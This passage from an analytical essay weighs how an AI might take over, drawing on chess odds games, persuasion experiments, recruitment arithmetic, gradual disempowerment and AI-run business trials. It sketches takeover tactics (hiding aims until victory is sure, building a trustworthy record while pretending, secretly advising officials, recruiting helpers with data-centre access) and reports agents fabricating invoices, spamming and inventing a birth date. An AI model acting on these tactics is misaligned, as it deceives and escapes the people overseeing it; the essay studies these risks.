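The results were about even when Stockfish lacked both bishops. When it lacked only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and played roughly 30 more before winning. A rook usually matters most late in the game, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the missing material.

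These results probably understate what superior play can do, since Stockfish's developers design it for normal games. A reader of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* raised this concern, crediting the writer Gwern. The history of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, suggests the reader was right. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in which the program played without a knight. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary version by 7 points to 3. By December the developers had trained a special network for playing with missing pieces. Still without a knight, the program beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, by 9.5 to 4.5.

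Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, has published many more results. The figures in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and Kaufman's posts in an online discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). In the second column, "3 min + 2 s" means the human starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with each move.

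| Leela plays without | Human's time | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | Won 8.5–0.5 |
| A knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
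| A queen, but the human lacks a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at fast chess | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | 1 min | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the site Lichess | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

Xiong was the only titled player to win more games than he lost in the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, drew a match of very fast games against Leela without its queen. At about three minutes a game, he lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

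Time to think makes a big difference. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 against grandmasters in three-minute games, but like one rated 2321 when its opponents had 90 minutes. The true gap may be smaller, since Leela did better against the stronger players in the slow event. Leela moved quickly in both, so most of the change must have come from the humans playing better. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, Leela would break even with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 if it started without a knight.

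A knight is about 8 percent of a side's points and a rook about 13 percent. So when people have hours to think, a very strong grandmaster can cancel out vastly superhuman play with a material lead of less than a tenth. When they have only minutes, even the world's best players usually lose with an extra rook. (Kaufman thinks the usual values overstate a rook's worth at the start of a game, so these percentages are rough.)

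An AI would therefore benefit from forcing people to make many decisions quickly, as it might in a cyberattack, while people would benefit from slowing things down. Leela similarly avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. In the 31 slow games Leela played without a rook, everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90. Outside chess, the equivalent of exchanging pieces would be a simple step that leaves little room for cleverness, such as cutting off an AI's power.

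Extra resources are also worth less to people who don't know how to use them. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight in chess is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. It is hard to tell whether governments facing a hostile AI would use their extra resources more like the master or the child.

### Why chess may mislead

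The handicaps in chess are small compared with those an AI might face. Without its queen, Leela still has more than three-quarters of its material by the usual point values, and it fully controls all its remaining pieces. An AI that people discovered early might have only some borrowed computers, while its opponents had armies, factories and the power supply. Leela's odds programs had also played more than a million games by December 2025, many against the same people repeatedly. No AI could rehearse a takeover in that way, although it might practise some parts of one, such as hacking.

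Other differences between chess and the real world favour the AI. As titotal acknowledges, the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which should help the more intelligent side. A chess player can't invent a new piece or persuade the other side's knights to defect. Chess players also take equal turns, whereas an AI that thinks quickly might make hundreds of moves before people made one. A reader of titotal's post added that an AI wouldn't let people know there was a fight until it was sure of winning. It may not manage that, since it could make mistakes or run out of time, but an AI that can wait has some choice about the odds at which it starts.

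It is also unclear whether intelligence matters more or less as a game becomes more complicated. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argued that it matters more, because tic-tac-toe has so few possible moves that intelligence soon stops helping, while chess has many more and the physical world has vastly more than chess. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel says it matters less, because he thinks complicated games are more chaotic, so numbers, position and resources count for more in them.

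Hoel imagines a game of chess against a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. Even someone who rarely plays could exchange pieces until it had nothing left. In *StarCraft*, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a great human player who started 30 seconds early would consistently beat a superintelligence, because thinking a hundred times faster wouldn't make its factories work any faster. In a game he calls Conquer the World, a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth. For the AI, this would be like starting *StarCraft* with a single worker when the enemy's bases already cover the map. Hoel argues that no strategy could reliably win from that position, and that an intelligent AI would know this.

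This argument is persuasive for a lone AI that starts with nothing and faces a united humanity. The chess results also support Hoel, since even a modest material lead can be enough when good players have time to use it. But the bases in his example belong to one player, while the world's armies and factories belong to thousands of competing governments and companies. Some of them may put an AI in charge of an army or a factory because it runs it well. One of Hoel's readers thought people were more likely to give an AI control willingly than to fight a war with it.

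Hoel's argument also depends on the word "consistently". An AI with a 10 percent chance of conquering the world would usually fail, but few people would find those odds reassuring. Hoel also asks how an AI that can't predict next week's weather could conquer the world, but human conquerors succeeded without being able to predict it.

### Contests closer to politics

*Diplomacy* is closer to politics than chess is, because it has seven players and shifting alliances. In 2022 Meta entered its AI, CICERO, in 40 online games against people who didn't know they were playing a machine. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. These results were good evidence that an AI could combine planning with negotiation. But CICERO started each game with about the same resources as everyone else, and players had only five minutes to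 negotiate each turn, which may have helped it, just as fast games help Leela. Its opponents could also forget the game afterwards, whereas a government betrayed by an AI would remember it for years.

Simulated crises are even closer to real power struggles, though they often measure what an AI is inclined to do rather than how skillfully it acts. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to imagine leading a nuclear-armed power and deciding whether to intervene in another country. It answered on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely invade"). He wrote five scenarios and set seven factors in each, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of deaths, to either high or low. This produced 5 × 2^7 = 640 versions, each of which he ran 100 times.

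The average answer was 35, and about a fifth were above 50. Strong public support raised the answer by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points. In most scenarios, it made little difference whether the opportunity to attack was about to disappear. That is mildly reassuring, because a closing opportunity is one of the main reasons for a rational side to attack early. However, it had a larger effect on the answers of two models that were more capable.

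The other models' average answers ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so models of broadly similar ability differed greatly in their willingness to fight. All of these models are now old, and nobody played out the wars to see whether the decisions were good. Chupilkin writes that earlier studies of models playing war games against one another often found them prone to escalation and less predictable than people.

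Forecasting tournaments, in which AIs and people estimate the chances of the same future events, could test Barak and Edelman's claim more directly. If they are right, an AI that beats the best human forecasters should lead most on questions about the next few weeks or months, and hardly at all on questions about politics ten years from now. An equally large lead on questions of every time span would be evidence against the claim. But the answers to the longest questions wouldn't be known for ten years, and even then, the tournament would test only prediction. An AI seeking power could also change events, and could revise its plans whenever it turned out to be wrong.

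## Could an AI get people to trust it, obey it and work for it?

Even the most powerful people do very little themselves. A president who orders an invasion relies on soldiers to fight it, officials to supply it and taxpayers to fund it, and would be helpless if they all refused. An AI without a body would need people even more, at least until it had robots to replace them.

People might cooperate with an AI for four reasons. It could persuade them that what it wanted was right, or it could pay them. It could hold an office that they felt bound to respect, as a president does. Or they could let it make decisions for them because it made better ones.

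### How persuasive AI already is

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, which *Science* published later that year. They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for one side of one of 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved people by 8.3 points more than a control group. When they told it to use facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6. (A ten-point shift means that someone goes from, say, 40 to 50 on the scale, not that ten people in a hundred change sides.)

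Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Training done after this initial stage mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second AI to predict which of at least 12 replies would persuade someone most. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o.

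Telling the AI about the person it was talking to added less than a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, but in the larger British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

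The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI that combined the most persuasive methods would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they had disagreed at first, and that 30 percent of its claims would be wrong. But one model didn't become more persuasive when they told it to make things up, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims.

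*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a 2025 *Nature* study in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. The study also included about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American, and Smithsonian Magazine puts the average shift in those two countries at ten points. A test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. The shift may have been smaller in the US presidential race because Americans had already heard most of what anyone could say about Trump. If so, it would be easier for an AI to change minds about an obscure regulation than about whether to switch it off, once that had become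 a famous controversy.

### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. None of these people knew whether their partner was human. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else.

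| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their scores rose by one point, which could be chance. The AI lost its lead over them only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when its speed and length were limited.

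If current AI understood its listeners far better than a champion debater does, it should have won at human speed as well. Its failure to do so counts against the idea that AI already has anything like Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower. But a hostile AI wouldn't agree to type slowly, and listeners in these text conversations were poor at noticing when the AI was wrong.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the two 2025 studies, about a third of the effect or slightly more remained after one month. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow, which matters a great deal for a struggle that could go on for twenty years.

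### From opinions to obedience

An AI seeking power would need people to act, and there is some evidence that AI can persuade them to. In the 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

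The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An AI that wanted help might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to try to convert opponents.

But signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away money they had just received. An engineer who disables a safety system for an AI risks losing a career and going to prison. Loyalty also means continuing to help as the costs rise and while friends, police and newspapers argue the other way. In these experiments, participants heard one side for a quarter of an hour and then answered some questions. An effect that shrinks to two points within a year might decide a close election, but it wouldn't keep a conspiracy together. (The winner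 of the election would also be a human politician, who might have no wish to share power with the AI.)

In public life, an AI would face opponents with persuasive AIs of their own. If these were equally persuasive, much of its advantage might cancel out. A misaligned AI would be in a stronger position if it were the one most people already consulted, because it could slightly favour its own side in millions of ordinary conversations without starting an argument.

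### Why people are hard to control

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Richard Hanania doubts that any amount of intelligence would let an AI talk its way to the top of the Chinese Communist Party. He sees zero chance of getting Xi Jinping to resign and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs. He thinks most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. For example, he thinks someone with an IQ of 120 would probably have better ideas about how America could bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything.

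Part of his reason is that the relationships in a group multiply faster than its members. Three people at a party form three pairs, and six people form fifteen. The roughly 100 million members of the Chinese Communist Party form about 5 quadrillion. An AI could avoid trying to understand all of them by taking one step at a time, starting with the engineers who control its off-switch. But Hanania points out that each step would be harder than the one before. An AI that could fool a few engineers couldn't necessarily take over a state, and the longer it took, the more time people would have to adjust and build rival AIs.

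Hanania, who calls himself a complete novice on AI, is probably right about persuasion. The party's leaders have spent their lives among ambitious rivals who wanted to manipulate them, and the party controls which websites and AI services most Chinese people can use. But the number of pairs makes the task look harder than it is, because very few people in a party-state make the important decisions. Xi rose to the top without understanding all 5 quadrillion relationships. An AI that could never have persuaded the party to let it into government might also get in if the party decided to use AI to run its ministries.

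In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), Adam Elkus objects that in stories about AI takeover, only the humans have bad luck. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that goes wrong in carrying out a plan, and Elkus thinks that its greatest source is other people. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost alone. His informants told his spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same to their superiors, and so he badly misjudged how the Ukrainians would respond. An AI that relied on human agents could be misled in the same way. People also cheat machines, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

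Elkus admits that this doesn't refute the takeover stories. It is still a good reason to expect an AI's schemes to go wrong often, especially those that need many people to behave as predicted. But Putin also had to deal with liars and fools, and he still gained control of Russia and kept it after his failure in Ukraine. An AI could check what its informants told it against thousands of other sources, though some of those would be false too.

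### Talking to everyone, recruiting a few

An AI may need help from only some of the people it approaches, not from a whole population or a politburo. Elkus himself retells a scenario in which some people refuse, but enough do what the AI wants, knowingly or not, to cause a catastrophe. An AI could also approach a great many people. If one developer could run 2 million copies, as estimated earlier, and each held one 14-minute conversation after another, they could talk to about 200 million people a day, and to every adult on Earth in about a month. The typical canvasser in the 2026 study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

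That assumes people would agree to talk. The participants in all these experiments chose to take part and were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such long conversations might be hard to get elsewhere. Websites and messaging services may also get better at keeping machines out.

Suppose that one adult in 100,000 would knowingly help a hostile AI. That would be almost 60,000 people worldwide, but the AI wouldn't know who they were. If it asked a million adults at random, it would find about ten. If one in a hundred of the others reported it, the authorities would receive about 10,000 reports. It could do much better by having harmless conversations first and asking only people who seemed sympathetic. It would also need helpers with useful access, and one night manager at a data centre would help it more than a thousand sympathisers without such access.

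One well-placed helper can be very valuable. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos at the same time as von Neumann, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He didn't need persuading, because he was already a communist. But the Soviet Union could use the design only because it had laboratories, mines and an army. An AI with no comparable organisation would gain much less from a helper like Fuchs, unless he gave it access to computers.

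An AI with money could also use people who would never knowingly help it. Someone could rent it a warehouse or deliver a package without learning who the customer was. Paid helpers would be less dependable than believers, though, since they could take a better offer or stop when the police began asking questions. An AI that couldn't go to court would also have trouble recovering money from a contractor who kept it without doing the work. It could hire a human agent to sign its contracts, but the agent could cheat it too.

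### Authority without rights

Grace lists social standing, allies and "evident trustworthiness" among the things besides intelligence that help people gain power, and doubts that AIs would have them in abundance. Nobody would be legally bound to obey an AI without rights or office, however well it reasoned. Legislators could change that, but an AI can't acquire the right to vote or hold office just by being good at its work.

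She also thinks AIs have a serious handicap as employees because people can't tell what they value or how they will behave. A misaligned AI does worse work, and an employer has to worry even about a well-meaning one because they can't be sure that it is. If a person with ordinary software could do the job nearly as well, a cautious employer would therefore choose the person.

This should slow AIs down, particularly in courts, armies and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. But people seldom insist on understanding something before they trust it. They trust doctors and airlines mostly because of their records, and a misaligned AI that could wait would have strong reason to build up a perfect one. People could tell from that record that the AI was able to do the work, but not what it would do once it had enough power to stop pretending.

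An AI could also exercise authority through an official who followed its advice. Grigori Rasputin, a peasant healer with no office, gained great influence in Russia because the Tsar's wife trusted him. His influence depended entirely on the royal couple and made him so many enemies that a group of nobles murdered him in 1916. An AI that secretly advised many officials, none of whom knew about the others, would be harder to remove.

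Grace doesn't think AIs' lack of rights reliably protects people from them. She imagines AIs that movingly describe themselves as a suffering, oppressed minority, creating a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power. In her scenario, this is prevented mainly because everyone understands the AIs' real aims, which would be little help against an AI that had hidden them.

### When handing over power pays

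People might also give AI power just because it was useful. Suppose that a bank's AI decides on 1,000 loans a day and gets 20 of them wrong. Staff who check every decision correct 15 of those mistakes, but they also reverse 15 decisions that were right. The checks cost money without reducing the number of mistakes, so the bank stops checking. That is a reasonable choice, but it means that the bank is no longer looking for the rare decision that serves some aim of the AI's own. A few years later, the bank may have no employees who know how to decide on loans.

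Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could lose control in this way, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They think large institutions serve people as well as they do because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People influence these institutions most obviously by voting and shopping, but both work better because the institutions can't function without people.

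If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, any company or country that insisted on using people would fall behind those that didn't. Institutions would then depend less and less on the people they are meant to serve. As people lost influence in one area, they would also find it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, companies run mostly by AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer needed their citizens' taxes would have less reason to listen to their complaints. Kulveit and his co-authors think that humans could permanently lose nearly all their influence, perhaps with catastrophic results. Something similar happens in Mohseni's model as an AI becomes independent of human help, but here it would happen to many institutions at once and would not require negotiation or threats.

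Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, yet politicians in many democracies treat them better than most other groups, because they vote and own property. Norway's government gets so much money from oil that it could manage with much less from taxpayers, but Norway is still a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, and many oil-rich countries that lacked them have become autocracies. So people can keep power long after others stop needing their work, if the laws that protect them are already strong. But pensioners and Norwegians live among officials, judges and soldiers who are human and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well those laws would hold if AIs did most of these jobs.

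Gradual disempowerment is also not quite the same as an AI winning a struggle. If every AI did only what its owners asked, people could still lose control of their institutions without any AI getting what it wanted. But a takeover would be far easier for a misaligned AI in such a world, because it might already be running the ministries and factories it would otherwise have to capture.

### The dispute of November 2026

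Some people in the AI industry expect such a handover, and some would welcome it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. He said that people shared this view because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one better than everyone dying.

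The disagreement became public on November 25. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed people would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles the case for self-driving cars, which is that insisting on a human driver seems wrong once a machine is clearly better at preventing deaths. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decided less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

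Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that letting an AI govern is different from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

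The report about Anthropic's employees relies on unnamed sources, and all of these executives run competing companies, so it is hard to know how common the view is. None of the executives publicly defended letting AI govern. But their companies all sell products that do more and more of people's work, and Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task may become hard to apply, because much of governing consists of tasks such as drafting a budget, choosing which tax returns to audit or deciding which patients to treat first. An AI that did all of these would have a good deal of power even if elected politicians signed every document.

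The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People in that position couldn't easily take back the decisions they had handed to an AI, even if the law allowed it. A health minister who lets an AI plan hospital budgets is still in charge if the ministry's staff can understand the plan, write a different one and run the hospitals for a month with the AI switched off.

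## Could an AI gain wealth and industry fast enough to dominate?

People who would never obey an AI might still work for it if it paid them, so an AI with enough money could get by with much less trust than a politician needs. It would first have to earn more than it cost to run, and several companies have let AIs try to do that with real businesses.

### What AI-run businesses earn

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic then switched to newer models with better tools and required them to check prices and delivery times before giving customers quotes. By December 2025 the shop rarely lost money in any given week, though people still approved its purchases and stacked the shelves.

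The AI was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Anthropic had put a second AI in charge of it to impose discipline, but this manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs used the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

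Andon Labs, which built the shop's hardware and software, also tests AIs in simulations. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and cope with late deliveries and demands for refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month.

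It is hard to say how well people would do. In the original simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), one person played for five hours and finished with $844. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the newer version. If so, Astra makes about a quarter of what a skilled person could, and at the recent pace of improvement the best AI would need almost five more years to catch up. But Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said he didn't think humans could do much better at running the real vending machine in Anthropic's office.

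AIs have done much worse when they had to attract customers from the street. In April 2026 an AI called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. It set up the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

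A shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an AI based on Claude, has had similar trouble. Good Morning America reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, while the rent was around $7,500 a month. One of Andon Labs' founders said that Luna could do each necessary task, but that making a profit might take "something more strategic".

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used the strongest models. Three AIs each thought up and ran five online businesses, and all 15 businesses lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser, and the rules barred the AIs from contacting strangers to sell them things (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

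| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It even turned away willing customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Fable's result is more informative. Only 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more, nearly enough to cover the $1,013 that its five businesses lost between them. (This assumes that the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, and none of these figures include the cost of running the AIs.)

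Giving the models fewer rules did not help. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so much spam that somebody complained publicly. An AI that raised money for a takeover this way would attract attention long before it was rich.

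Three days is a harsh test, since few human founders make a profit in their first week. But the same weakness also appeared in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, where the AI improved a phone app in several ways and then spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users, and the experiment lost $447.

An AI might do better by selling its labour. A year of AI research costs about $7,500 by the earlier estimate, compared with $238,000 for a human expert. An AI that charged half the human price would make over $110,000 a year from each copy, as long as it could find clients. But anyone can rent a similar AI, so competition would soon push the price down towards the cost.

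### Who owns the money

Under present law, an AI can't own anything. Lichtenberg explains that the two full-time workers Luna hired are legally employees of Andon Labs. Luna recommended dismissing one worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of Anthropic's staff without asking them to approve any deal, but the staff, not the agents, owned the belongings.

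Even small formalities get in the way. Some of the websites in Andon Labs' newest test asked for a date of birth, which an AI doesn't have. Gemini twice made one up, while Fable refused to, because that would be a false statement about identity.

Ownership matters because the owner decides what happens to the profits. If an AI makes $100 million a year for a company, the company can pay all of it out as dividends or spend it on replacing the AI with a better one. A human manager who did as well could save some of their salary, but an AI with plans of its own would have to embezzle the money or persuade the company to spend it on something that also served those plans.

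An AI could get around this by keeping cryptocurrency in an account that only it could open, or by paying someone to own a company on its behalf. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already makes it possible for software to control a company with no human members. But a suspicious government could freeze the company's bank accounts and seize its warehouses. Wealth is a form of power mostly because courts and police protect it, so an AI that relied on wealth alone would need its opponents to protect its property until very late in the struggle.

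An AI or its owner would also need enormous wealth to dominate economically. A fortune of $1 trillion would be 0.25 percent of the world's roughly $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other productive capital. Their wealth would need to grow much faster than everyone else's for years.

### How a leader could outgrow everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson describes how the leading country in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

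Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, with output rising by a similar percentage each year and doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size doesn't change. Suppose one starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and both grow by 5 percent a year. After 15 years they produce about 125 and 83, and the larger one still has 60 percent of the total.

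Davidson expects growth to become faster than exponential once AIs and robots can do all the work that people do. At present, a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, who take about twenty years to grow up. If it could build workers too, doubling its machines and robots would double its output. The larger economy could also do more research, which would make each robot more productive, so the next doubling would take less time. He illustrates this with the formula

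Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, and t is the number of years since then. The formula assumes that a country's growth rate is k times its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.001 a year, the country with an output of 60 first grows at 6 percent a year and the country with 40 at 4 percent. After 15 years the leader produces 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the follower 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

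| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Most of the gap opens in the last few years, when the formula is least believable. The formula makes the leader's output infinite after 16.7 years, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then. If neither country could ever grow by more than about 15 percent a year, for example, the leader's share would level off at about 78 percent. That would be a large lead, but the follower could still afford a powerful army.

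### Trade, suppliers and copying

Davidson's simple model treats each country as isolated. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters instead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that because of its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

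No country makes everything it needs either. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build them. But Davidson points out that a break in trade would hurt every country. If output fell to a third everywhere, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. That country could also reduce its dependence gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade deals that let it keep growing faster than the others. If its economy doubled every year or faster, even a large loss of output might set it back only briefly.

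He finds technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's inventions to followers, much harder to answer. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent, which is largely how Japan and later China grew so fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that results improved with more computation, made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also buy robots and take them apart to copy them.

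In the worked example, copying could remove the leader's growth advantage completely. If both countries could use every invention as soon as either made it, the growth rate of each would depend on their combined output of 100. Both would start at 10 percent a year, and the leader's share would stay at 60 percent. Both would also grow faster than they could alone, so the leader would have to give up some growth to keep its inventions to itself.

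The location of factories makes this worse for the leader. An American AI could design a better robot, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Davidson imagines AI companies competing to advise German manufacturers, who would then own the robots and use them to build more. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. He thinks it would do so only if a small group had seized power, or if allied countries wanted to leave authoritarian ones behind.

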